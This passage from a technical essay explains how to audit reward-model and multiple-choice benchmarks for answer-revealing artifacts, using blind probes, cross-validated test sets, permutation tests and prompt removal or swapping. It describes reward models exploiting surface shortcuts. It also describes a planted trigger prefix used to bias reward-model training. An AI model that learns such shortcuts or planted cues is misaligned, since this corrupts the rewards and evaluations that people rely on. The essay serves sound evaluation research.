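| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 51 |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question because GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong ones. The blind score rose by two points even though chance fell from 25% to 10%. This fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that language models leave stronger artifacts than crowd workers do.

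Chandak and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with roughly 500 million parameters. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on the revised TruthfulQA, MMLU and HellaSwag. It learned nothing on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, apparently because it couldn't handle ten options at once. A preference pair has only two options, so a small encoder should often be enough.

Asking a language model to guess, without training it, is a much weaker test. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with only the options, and 41% after fine-tuning. GoldenSwag is a set of HellaSwag questions selected partly to reduce the number that can be answered from the options alone. Models that guess from the options without fine-tuning do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better.

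Some cues appear only when the options are compared with one another. One chemistry question in MMLU-Pro asks for a change in entropy. Nine of the ten options have the unit J/K, and the correct one, "0", does not. The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja calculated that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without the questions, on a sample where guessing gets 22.4%. The tree discards options that imply another option, looks for the odd one out, and guesses among whatever remains. Their implementation, which used a language model for both judgments, scored 66.6%. TruthfulQA's creators explain in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that they had written many reference answers as paraphrases of others, for use in grading free-form answers, so the false options resembled one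 another.

The revised version of TruthfulQA has only two options per question, so a classifier can't pick the odd one out, yet it can still reach 83% accuracy from the answers alone. Some of that accuracy may come from general knowledge. For example, one question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and a language model can recognize as false the answer that watermelons grow in your stomach without seeing the question. A fine-tuned model's accuracy combines the effect of such knowledge with that of whatever the model learned from the other answers in the dataset.

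### Training on the test set

A classifier needs labeled pairs to train on, but most benchmarks have only a test set. When a benchmark had no training data, Chandak and colleagues trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half. For the 790 pairs of the revised TruthfulQA, this split leaves about 395 for training and 395 for testing.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use cross-validation instead, so that every item serves for both training and testing. They developed the procedure for benchmarks with questions about images and videos. Their probe, the language model Qwen2-7B, reads the questions and answer options without the image, so the image has the role that the prompt has in a preference pair. The procedure has six steps:

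1. Divide the test set into five parts, or folds.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the language model on four of them.
3. For each item x in the fifth fold, record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This is the item's bias score, s(x).
4. Repeat until every fold has served as the fifth one.
5. Average s(x) over all items to get the held-out score.
6. Score the same items with the same language model before any fine-tuning, and subtract this from the held-out score.

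The last step compares the trained and untrained models, neither of which sees the prompt. Both can draw on their earlier training, but only the trained model can also use patterns from the other four folds. The gap in their accuracy therefore estimates how much patterns within the test set help predict its labels.

| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | Trained on other folds (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
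| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gaps before rounding. VSI-Bench also has questions with numerical answers, for which s(x) measures how close the probe's answer comes.)

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench test spatial understanding with questions made from templates, and the templates leave patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them. A model can learn this from the other folds, though it couldn't predict it without them.

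MMMU's questions require a lot of knowledge and were not generated from templates. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, the best blind result Brown and colleagues report for it on any benchmark. Training on the other folds did not improve Qwen2-7B's score. Blind success on MMMU therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge that models already have. Without training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2%) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%), but training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions. A test without training would have rated the two as equally sound.

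The gap depends on the metric. For MMMU, it is −0.7 points in average probability but +5.4 in accuracy. For example, suppose an untrained probe gives the chosen response a probability of 0.90 in one pair and 0.45 in another, for an average of 0.675 and an accuracy of 50%. If the probabilities after training are 0.60 and 0.55, the average falls to 0.575 but accuracy rises to 100%. For preference pairs, accuracy is the better headline figure because reward model benchmarks report it. The individual values of s(x) are still useful for finding the pairs that are easiest to guess, and Brown and colleagues used such scores to prune benchmarks.

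Learning the answer format can also be mistaken for learning a pattern. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues scored those answers as random guesses. If they had counted them as wrong, the gap would have been 18.4 points instead of 13.1. With preference pairs, comparing only the probabilities of "A" and "B" avoids most of this problem.

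The score before training is meaningful only for a language model that can answer the question "Which of these two responses is better?" A probe that scores responses separately usually starts with a random final layer, so its choices before training are arbitrary. Suppose the language model picks the chosen response in 62% of pairs before training and 74% after. Then 12 points above chance come from what the model already took to be a good response, and 12 more come from training on the other folds. This division is only approximate, because training may teach the model just that "chosen" means "true" in this benchmark, and the model then uses knowledge it already had to pick the true response. Whether prior knowledge counts against a benchmark is a separate question.

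The probe learns from test answers, which no reward model should ever see, so Brown and colleagues treat its held-out score as a stress test for designers, not as a measure of how any model behaves. But models can learn the same patterns from other data. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using scenes that are not in the test set, and fine-tuned a video model on them. Its score on VSI-Bench without the video rose from 25.9% to 44.7%. Reward models face a similar risk when their training data comes from the same models, instructions and filters as the benchmark.

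The method requires little computing time. All five rounds took about 36 minutes for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench on a single high-end graphics processor. Long chatbot responses would take longer.

The held-out score is reliable only if the held-out fold plays no part in any decision about the classifier. Trying ten learning rates and reporting the best held-out result would inflate it. Brown and colleagues used one configuration for all five benchmarks and took their validation data from the training folds. Some hand-made features use labels, such as how often a certain object is the right answer. To check that hand-made features don't leak the held-out labels, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling those labels and confirming that no feature value in the held-out fold changes.

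### Keeping related pairs in the same fold

Random folds can put closely related items in both the training and test sets. VSI-Bench asks many questions about each scene, so a probe can learn something about a scene from one question and use it in another. Brown and colleagues tested this by keeping all questions about a scene in the same fold. The score of a random forest, a fast classifier that used hand-made features, fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Guessing the most common answer for each type of question scores 34.0%, so the forest lost nearly half of its margin over that baseline. The language model's gap shrank much less, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. On CV-Bench, where the questions were grouped by image, the forest's score barely changed (56.1% to 55.7%).

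Preference pairs should be grouped first by prompt when they are split into training and test sets, because responses to the same prompt share names, facts and phrases. A probe trained on a pair in which the response containing "Canberra" won will pick the response containing "Canberra" in another pair from that prompt.

If pairs in the training and test data share a response, the probe can memorize it. A benchmark that compares one good response with three bad ones yields three pairs with the same chosen response. *RM-Bench* (2024) has nine pairs for every original pair of responses. If these are assigned at random to five folds, then when one pair is tested, each of the other eight has an 80% chance of being in the training data. The chance that all eight are absent is about 0.2⁸, or three in a million. A probe could therefore score far above 50% by memorizing which content was chosen,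 even if no general pattern separates chosen from rejected responses.

Pairs can also be linked through other pairs. If pairs 1 and 2 share a prompt, and pairs 2 and 3 share a response, all three belong in one fold. Pairs with near-duplicate prompts or responses, such as two prompts that differ only in a number, belong together too.

The main score should come from folds grouped by prompt and response, with every source dataset represented in training. If each source is kept in a single fold, the probe never trains on the source it is tested on, so the score shows only whether patterns carry over between sources and misses artifacts that exist in just one. For example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen response in one RewardBench subset, and Alpaca 7B wrote every rejected one. A probe trained on the other subsets might never learn to tell those two models' responses apart. A second run that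 holds out whole sources shows how general the patterns are. Brown and colleagues likewise recommend that designers report results for both random and grouped folds.

### Telling a signal from luck

A probe that only guesses will still be above 50% about half of the time. On n independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(0.25/n)

With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 points, so 58% accuracy is 1.6 standard errors above chance. Random guessing would do at least as well about 7% of the time. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the same accuracy is 3.2 standard errors above chance, and random guessing would match it less than once in a thousand attempts. In a subset of 25 pairs, the standard error is 10 points, so even 65% is weak evidence that the classifier beats chance.

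The same arithmetic gives the number of pairs a benchmark needs to detect a given leak. The table assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of a significant result.

| True blind accuracy (%) | Pairs needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 52 | 3,900 |
| 55 | 620 |
| 58 | 240 |
| 60 | 150 |
| 65 | 70 |

These numbers are optimistic for a trained probe because they are calculated for a fixed accuracy. A small benchmark makes the result noisier and also leaves less data to train the probe, which is why the four smallest datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested are so hard to interpret.

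The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If related pairs tend to be right or wrong together, the benchmark holds less information than the same number of independent pairs would. For groups of m pairs whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, with 900 pairs in groups of nine and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5, so the benchmark is equivalent to 180 independent pairs. An accuracy of 58% is then 2.1 standard errors above chance instead of 4.8.

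Label permutation handles most of these complications. The test swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs, reruns the whole procedure, including training, and records the accuracy. Many repetitions show the range of accuracies to expect when the labels carry no information. If k of the N repetitions score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). When pairs share a response, the test must swap all of them or none, since otherwise the same response could be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. Thousands of repetitions run quickly with a classifier that has only a few inputs, but at 36 minutes per run, 99 repetitions with a large language model would take about 59 hours. A practical compromise is to run the full permutation test with a bag-of-words probe and only a handful of repetitions with the language model.

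Permutation also exposes programming errors. The permuted accuracies should average about 50%. If they average 90%, the probe is using information other than the text, most likely because the code still puts the chosen response first.

Benchmarks often have many subsets, and testing each one makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent subsets and no artifacts in any of them, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a subset of 100 pairs, a single test at the 5% level requires 59 correct guesses, and correcting for 20 subsets raises this to 65. The overall accuracy needs no correction if the tester decided beforehand to treat it as the main result.

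### Planting an artifact to test the probe

A score near 50% can mean that the pairs have no artifacts or that the probe is bad at detecting them. One can tell which by planting an artifact and checking whether the probe detects it.

Liu and colleagues did something similar for reward models. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of each chosen response in the training data with 10% probability. They then trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with extra pairs designed to cancel artifacts. For each prompt, they sampled 8 or 64 responses, added the same words to some of them at random, and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The ordinary model's top choice was more likely to contain the planted words than the other model's.

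The same prefix works as a control for a probe, this time in the test pairs. It can't raise the accuracy by much. If 10% of the chosen responses carry it and nothing else separates chosen from rejected, a perfect probe solves those pairs and guesses on the rest:

0.10 + 0.90/2 = 55%

If the benchmark's blind accuracy is already 60% and the prefix is unrelated to the existing cues, a perfect probe would raise it to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64%.

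An accuracy of 55% is only two standard errors above chance on 400 pairs and one on 100, so overall accuracy is a poor way to read the control on a small benchmark. It is better to score only the pairs with the prefix, which the tester can identify. About 40 of 400 pairs have it, and a working probe should get nearly all of them right when they are in the held-out fold. If it does not, its 50% accuracy on the original pairs is little evidence that they are clean.

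A fixed phrase at the start of a response is among the easiest artifacts to detect, so passing this control shows that the training code works, but not that the probe would detect a subtle difference in tone. Inserting the cue at a lower rate makes the control harder, as does using a cue with varied wording, such as a closing offer of further help.

### The missing results for reward model benchmarks

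There seems to be no published response-only classifier for any of the main reward model benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) or JudgeBench, which tests language models as judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collects new prompts from people instead of reusing prompts from older evaluations, and reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original. But a harder benchmark with new prompts can still have cues in its responses that reveal which one is preferred.

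*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a decoder designed to recover the prompt from a response. On 300 preference pairs, 100 of them from the safety section of RewardBench 2, it distinguished chosen from rejected responses with an accuracy near 50%. The decoder learned to match responses to prompts, not to predict preference labels, so its training did not reward picking up cues that separate chosen from rejected responses. Its low accuracy is therefore not evidence that the pairs are free of artifacts.

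The closest thing to a real audit is of a more specialized benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which contains 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions in three domains. Both answers in a pair are meant to be of equal general quality, but only the chosen one meets the particular user's needs. Its creators trained two logistic regressions on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. One used the frequencies of 150 function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). The other used five measurements: length, number of sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. Both classifiers are closer to surface-feature baselines than to probes that use the full text.

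| Features | Art (%) | Lifestyle (%) | Society (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Five style measurements | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.9 |

*Personalized RewardBench* notes that neither classifier exceeds 65% accuracy and concludes that style alone can't reliably separate the answers. But the results suggest that the classifiers can still tell the answers apart better than chance. The paper doesn't make clear whether the accuracies refer to pairs or single answers. If they refer to pairs, the three test portions hold roughly 150 to 215 pairs each, and all six results are at least three standard errors above chance. If they refer to single answers, comparing the two answers in each pair would probably give even higher accuracies.

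The benchmark's creators report results by domain for six general-purpose reward models, which scored between 48.6% and 66.7% on Art. A classifier that counts function words beats four of the six there. In the other two domains, the better of the two style classifiers beats only one reward model. The comparison favors the classifiers, because they trained on data from the same benchmark and the reward models did not. Even so, a reward model's 65% on Art does not prove that it scores responses by what the user wants.

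As a second defense, the creators had a language model rewrite every answer in different words, and the average accuracy of the six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points. This suggests that the reward models did not depend on exact phrasing. But the rewritten answers may still differ in style, and the creators did not report how the two style classifiers perform on them.

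## Removing or swapping the prompt of an existing reward model

Deleting the prompt from a trained reward model's input turns the model into a prompt-free baseline. This requires no further training, and on a benchmark of a few thousand pairs it takes only a few extra scoring runs.

### Running the check

The gap of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The check compares gaps with and without the true prompt:

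1. Score every pair under its true prompt and record the gap.
2. Score it again with an empty prompt, leaving the rest of the input format unchanged.
3. Draw a few prompts at random from other items, say four per pair, and score both responses under each of them. This is prompt swapping. Skip any prompt that nearly duplicates the true one.
4. For each condition, compute the accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response changed, and the correlation between the new gaps and the original ones.

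The drop in accuracy can understate how often removing the prompt changes a model's preference. Suppose a model ranks 60 of 400 pairs correctly only with the prompt and 30 correctly only without it. Removing the prompt lowers its accuracy by 30/400, or 7.5 points, but changes its preference in 90 pairs, more than a fifth. The standard error of the drop also depends on the number of changed pairs, and here it is √(60 + 30 − 30²/400)/400, or about 2.3 points.

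Raw scores are a poor guide to whether the prompt affects the ranking. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored each chatbot response under its own prompt and four random ones. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the response's own prompt gave the highest of the five scores 88 to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The models' scores clearly depend on whether the prompt matches the response. But if two responses score 5 and 3 under the true prompt and 1 and −1 under a wrong one, both lose four points, and the gap and ranking stay the same.

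### The model and the data

Removing or swapping the prompt measures how much one reward model uses the prompt to rank these pairs, while a probe measures how well the responses alone predict the labels. The table covers the four combinations of results and assumes that the model makes good use of whatever information it relies on.

| Can a probe solve the pairs blind? | Does the model use the prompt? | Accuracy, true prompt | Accuracy, empty or random prompt | Gaps after the change |
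|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | High | Equally high | Unchanged |
| Yes | Yes | High | Between about 50% and nearly as high | Different |
| No | Yes | High | About 50% | Different, often reversed |
| No | No | About 50% | About 50% | Unchanged |

A model that uses the prompt on blind-solvable pairs may combine it with cues in the responses, or may have learned to ignore those cues. If it ignores them, its scores look the same as on clean pairs, and only a probe can reveal the difference.

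If an existing reward model scores well above 50% without the prompt, the pairs can be partly solved from the responses alone. A score near 50% is much weaker evidence that the pairs are free of artifacts, because the model was not trained to find this benchmark's cues.

### Math reward models without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the check on reward models for mathematics, which estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. They removed the question, changed its numbers at random, or replaced it with the question from another problem.

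They first measured how much the score of a single solution changed. Removing the question had the smallest effect, swapping it had a larger one, and changing the numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. This makes sense if the solution repeats the quantities in the question, because a wrong question would then contradict the solution and a missing one would not. The ranking of solutions also stayed closer to the original when the question was removed than when it was swapped.

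Xu and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test whether the changes mattered in practice. A language model writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. The accuracy of these answers shows how well the reward model selects. The table gives averages over four sets of math problems, with 16 solutions per problem for the Qwen model and 8 for the much weaker Llama model. An outcome reward model learns from whether whole solutions are correct, and a process reward model learns from labels on individual steps.

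| Solutions by | Reward model | No reward model (%) | With question (%) | Question removed (%) | Question swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 7B, process | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

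With the smaller Skywork model, removing the question lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues take such results as evidence that reward models' scores depend more on a solution's coherence than on its fit to the problem. But the language model scored 64.4% without a reward model, and the reward model added only 2.1 points, so the average could have fallen by only about that much if removing the question had left the reward model with no ability to select solutions. Some of the differences are also tiny in absolute terms. On MATH500, removing the question raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.0%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

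A more informative measure is the share of the reward model's gain that remains when the question is removed. The two Skywork models kept 81% and 93% of their gain over no reward model, and the two Llama reward models kept 71% and 77%. The Llama figures deserve more weight because those reward models add 8 to 10 points, which is enough for a real loss to be visible.

When the question was swapped instead of removed, the larger Skywork model lost nine tenths of its gain, and both Llama reward models selected worse answers than the language model gave without them. A reward model that ignored the question would have made the same selections as before, so these models evidently use it, although they can often rank complete solutions without it.

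### Splitting the gap into two parts

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took response pairs from two ordinary preference datasets and rescored them under randomly drawn prompts, using QRM-Llama3-8B, a general-purpose reward model. On average, the reward gap between the two responses was about the same under a random prompt as under the original one.

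Mao and colleagues attribute this to how reward models learn. A given pair of responses normally occurs with only one prompt, so widening the gap between their rewards lowers the training loss whether or not the gap depends on the prompt. Memorizing which responses won may also have contributed, since the model had trained on both datasets. Testing on pairs the model has never seen avoids this problem.

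The result is compatible with the strong reaction to wrong prompts in *Poolwise*, because an equal drop in both responses' scores doesn't change the gap between them.

Mao and colleagues then divide the gap into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. In the notation of the first section, these are b(A) − b(B) and c(x, A) − c(x, B). The scores alone don't determine the division. Adding 1 to the first part and subtracting 1 from the second under every prompt would leave all the gaps unchanged. Mao and colleagues therefore add a condition: once the prompt-free part is gone, what remains must favor neither response on average. If d(x) is the gap under prompt x and g is the prompt-free part, then g has to satisfy

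average over prompts x of σ(d(x) − g) = 1/2

For example, suppose a pair has a gap of +3 under one prompt and +1 under another, and the two prompts are equally likely. The solution is g = +2. The prompt-related parts are then +1 and −1, or probabilities of 73% and 27%, which average 50%. The model prefers the same response under both prompts, but the second prompt's contribution to that preference is negative.

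With more prompts there is usually no simple formula for g, but the average falls steadily as g rises, so a binary search can find g. The search starts with an interval that must contain g, such as −8 to 8, and tries the midpoint. At 0 the average is 84%, which is too high, so g must lie between 0 and 8. At 4 the average is 16%, which is too low, so g must lie between 0 and 4. The next midpoint, 2, gives exactly 50%. In general, the search keeps halving the interval until it is as narrow as the tester wants, and it requires no additional model.

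Mao and colleagues reject a simpler definition, the average score of each response over many prompts. Bradley–Terry training doesn't put scores from different prompts on a common scale, so a few prompts can dominate the average. In their extreme example, response A scores 1,000,000 and response B scores 0 under 0.1% of prompts, while A scores 0 and B scores 1 under the rest. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, so A looks far better, although B wins under 99.9% of prompts. A probability is always between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of any one prompt.

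The average gap can have the same problem. If four equally likely prompts give gaps of +9, −1, −1 and −1, the mean is +1.5, which favors the first response. The condition gives g ≈ −0.3, which favors the second response, which wins under three of the four prompts.

The value of g also depends on how likely each prompt is, given the two responses. A tester with access to the language model that wrote the responses can compute the probability of each response under each prompt and use these probabilities as weights. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the sampled prompts. In the first example, if the true prompt gave the gap of +3 and had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, g would rise from 2 to about 2.8. With a weight of 1, the whole gap would count as prompt-free. Anyone reporting such a split should therefore include the weights,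 and equal weights are easier to interpret for auditing a benchmark.

Mao and colleagues tested the split on data with a known artifact. They trained a small reward model on pairs in which the longer response was chosen 80% of the time. During training, the prompt-free part of the gap rose quickly in that 80% and fell in the other 20%, as one would expect if the model was learning to prefer length. They acknowledge that the two parts may not simply add up in every reward model, which would make the values inaccurate. The split is probably more useful for finding suspicious pairs than for measuring exactly how much of a score is prompt-free.

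### Judges without their source

Removing the context can be far more damaging when the labels depend on it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested language models as judges of whether a source document supports a claim. The source corresponds to the prompt in a preference pair. They used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven fact-checking datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

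The three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. These judges clearly use the source and can do little without it. A trained probe might still do better than they did on the claims alone.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a judge on HaluEval QA, the set of correct and hallucinated answers in the SURFACE6 audit. When the judge saw the question but not the supporting facts, its balanced accuracy was about 0.65. Without the question, it rose to about 0.79. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and only 20% when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and reject others, though the instructions in the two conditions also differed in wording. The audit's six surface features were enough to label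 94.4% of these answers correctly, so a tester who relied on the judge would have greatly underestimated the artifact.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the judge on answers that a language model had written from retrieved passages, including a condition where they replaced the source with one of similar length from another item. For each error-free answer, the judge raised 7.5 false alarms with the right source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with the wrong one. Wrong context did more harm than missing context, as it did with the math problems, so results for empty and swapped prompts should be reported separately.

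### Text-only shortcuts in reward models for images

Experiments with images allow a direct comparison of the check with a probe. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. They trained models on each of three preference datasets and removed the images during training, testing, both or neither. The questions stayed in the input, so the text-only models were not fully prompt-free. The table shows pairwise accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs.

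| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

Removing the images from an existing model, the check described in this section, lowered average accuracy from 91.4% to 88.5% (a drop of 2.8 points when calculated from unrounded figures). This shows that the full model makes little use of the images on these pairs. A probe trained and tested without images reached 90.1%, which shows that text alone is enough to solve nearly all the pairs that the full model solves.

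Length explains only part of this. In POVID's training pairs, the chosen answer is the longer one 31.5% of the time, so picking the shorter answer would be right at most 68.5% of the time, far below 99.5%. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly.

The shortcuts fail on other data. Models trained with images averaged 91.4% on test pairs from their own dataset but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Li and colleagues split these unfamiliar pairs into those the matching text-only model got right and those it got wrong. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points. Some of those pairs may be harder, but a gap this large suggests that these models had learned many of the same shortcuts as the text-only ones, even though they had the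 images throughout training.

### When the substitute prompt confuses the model

The main weakness of the check is that ordinary training data contain no empty prompts and few responses unrelated to their prompts. Accuracy may therefore drop either because the model lost information it needed or because it can't handle such unusual input. Stable accuracy is easier to interpret, because unusual input can't explain why a model still picks the chosen response in 80% of pairs.

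The image experiments give a rough idea of how much this can matter. When tested without images, models trained without them averaged 90.1%, and models trained with them averaged 88.5%. Both had the same text, so more than half of the 2.8-point loss came from how the models had learned to use the text, not from missing information.

Formatting can have a much larger effect. In *Poolwise*, a random prompt lowered a response's score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the marker that ends the text, this penalty shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one. A tester who deletes the prompt by rebuilding the input could easily remove this marker by accident. In multi-turn conversations, the tester also has to decide whether "the prompt" includes the earlier turns, since removing those alone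 shifted the final responses' scores by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations.

The check doesn't suit implicit reward models, which score a response by comparing the probabilities that two language models give it. Mao and colleagues excluded them because these scores can become very unstable when the prompt and response don't belong together.

A simple control is to pair some responses with copies whose words are in random order, since the better response is clear without a prompt. If the reward model prefers the intact version with the true prompt but not with an empty one, the empty prompt has disrupted the model, and its accuracy in that condition is weak evidence about artifacts. This control detects only severe failures, so a harder version, in which the copies contain small grammatical errors, is also worth running.

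It also helps to compare several substitutes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used most of those below.

| Substitute | Use in the check |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | Removes all information, but is the least natural input |
| Generic instruction, such as "Please respond." | Removes the information while keeping a normal format |
| Random prompt | A natural prompt that doesn't fit the responses |
| Random prompt of similar length | Rules out an effect of prompt length |
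| Prompt on the same subject with a different request | Tests for more than recognition of the subject |
| Paraphrase of the true prompt | Shows how much scores move when the request stays the same |

If accuracy falls by a similar amount with an empty prompt, a generic instruction and random prompts, the most likely cause is missing information. If it falls only with the empty prompt, the unusual format is a better explanation. Paraphrases provide a baseline for ordinary variation, and in *Poolwise* they accounted for only 1 to 5% of the variance in scores. When the new prompt is on the same subject, the change in the gap is more useful than accuracy, which is hard to interpret because the originally chosen response may still be the better one.

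The best way to avoid strange inputs is to use two natural prompts that both fit the responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) did this with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scoring identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, such as a person's race or gender. Any change in a response's score must therefore come from the prompt. The researchers found that the model gave a bonus to responses written for the version of the prompt being scored, which can change the ranking. They distinguish this bonus from a constant preference for one version of the prompt, which cancels when the model compares responses to the same prompt.

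In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) made the correct label depend on the prompt. They started with four responses to the same request in different styles, then had language models write a prompt for each response that made it the best of the four. For a definition of armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. For any two of the responses, the correct choice changes depending on which response's prompt is used, so a model that ignores the prompt gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. Its accuracy is 50% on pairs and 25% when picking the best of four, whatever cues the responses contain.

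The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested on pairs was again Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with 70.0% accuracy. The highest accuracy for picking the best of four responses was 49.3%. These scores are well above what a prompt-free baseline could achieve, so the leading models use the prompt to rank responses. But in *Poolwise*, the same Skywork model gave the highest score to a response's own prompt 99% of the time. Matching a response to its prompt is evidently much easier than picking which of several relevant responses fits a prompt best.

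Testers can also keep the true prompt and change the response. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* used a language model to rewrite helpful responses into two long versions, one on topic and one that drifted slightly from the request. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. After training that rewarded a closer match between response and prompt, the figure was 64.2%. Every input in this test has a normal prompt and a fluent, mostly relevant response, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the ordinary model's failure.

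## Tracing the signal to how the pairs were built

Above-chance blind accuracy shows that something in the responses predicts the label, but not what it is or how it got there. The best place to look is the account of how people made the pairs, since each method should leave its own trace. A tester who knows the method can predict the trace, remove it from the responses and see whether accuracy falls.

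### Five ways to make a pair

The traces in this table are predictions from the construction methods, not measurements.

| How the pair came about | Expected trace in the responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A strong model wrote the chosen response and a weak one the rejected response | Vocabulary, length and formatting typical of each model | AlpacaEval Easy in RewardBench |
| A person wrote the chosen response and a model the rejected one | Terse or irregular text against stock phrases and regular layout | Math in RewardBench |
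| One response refuses and the other complies | Apologies and "I can't" near the start, and a large difference in length | Safety in both benchmarks |
| Somebody put an error into a correct answer | Almost nothing outside the changed words | Possibly code in RewardBench |
| The rejected response answers a different or altered prompt | Nothing, unless the altered prompts call for another kind of answer | Focus in RewardBench 2 |

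An inserted error should be hard to find by counting words, because the two texts are nearly the same and most of the counts cancel. A fine-tuned language model may still detect the error, but the error is what the pair is supposed to test. Responses to altered prompts should be hard for any prompt-free baseline to detect, because each one is a good answer to some question, like "Sydney" in the pair about the capital of Australia.

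### Who wrote what in RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues assembled the core of RewardBench from 23 subsets, most of them based on existing datasets.

| Subset | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 70B | Davinci-003 |
| MT Bench Easy, Medium, Hard | 28, 40, 37 | Various models, higher rating from GPT-4 | Various models, lower rating |
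| LLMBar Natural | 100 | Better of two existing responses | Worse of the two |
| LLMBar Neighbor, GPTInst | 134, 92 | Answer to the prompt | Answer to a similar prompt |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | Answer to the prompt | Deliberately unhelpful answer by GPT-4 |
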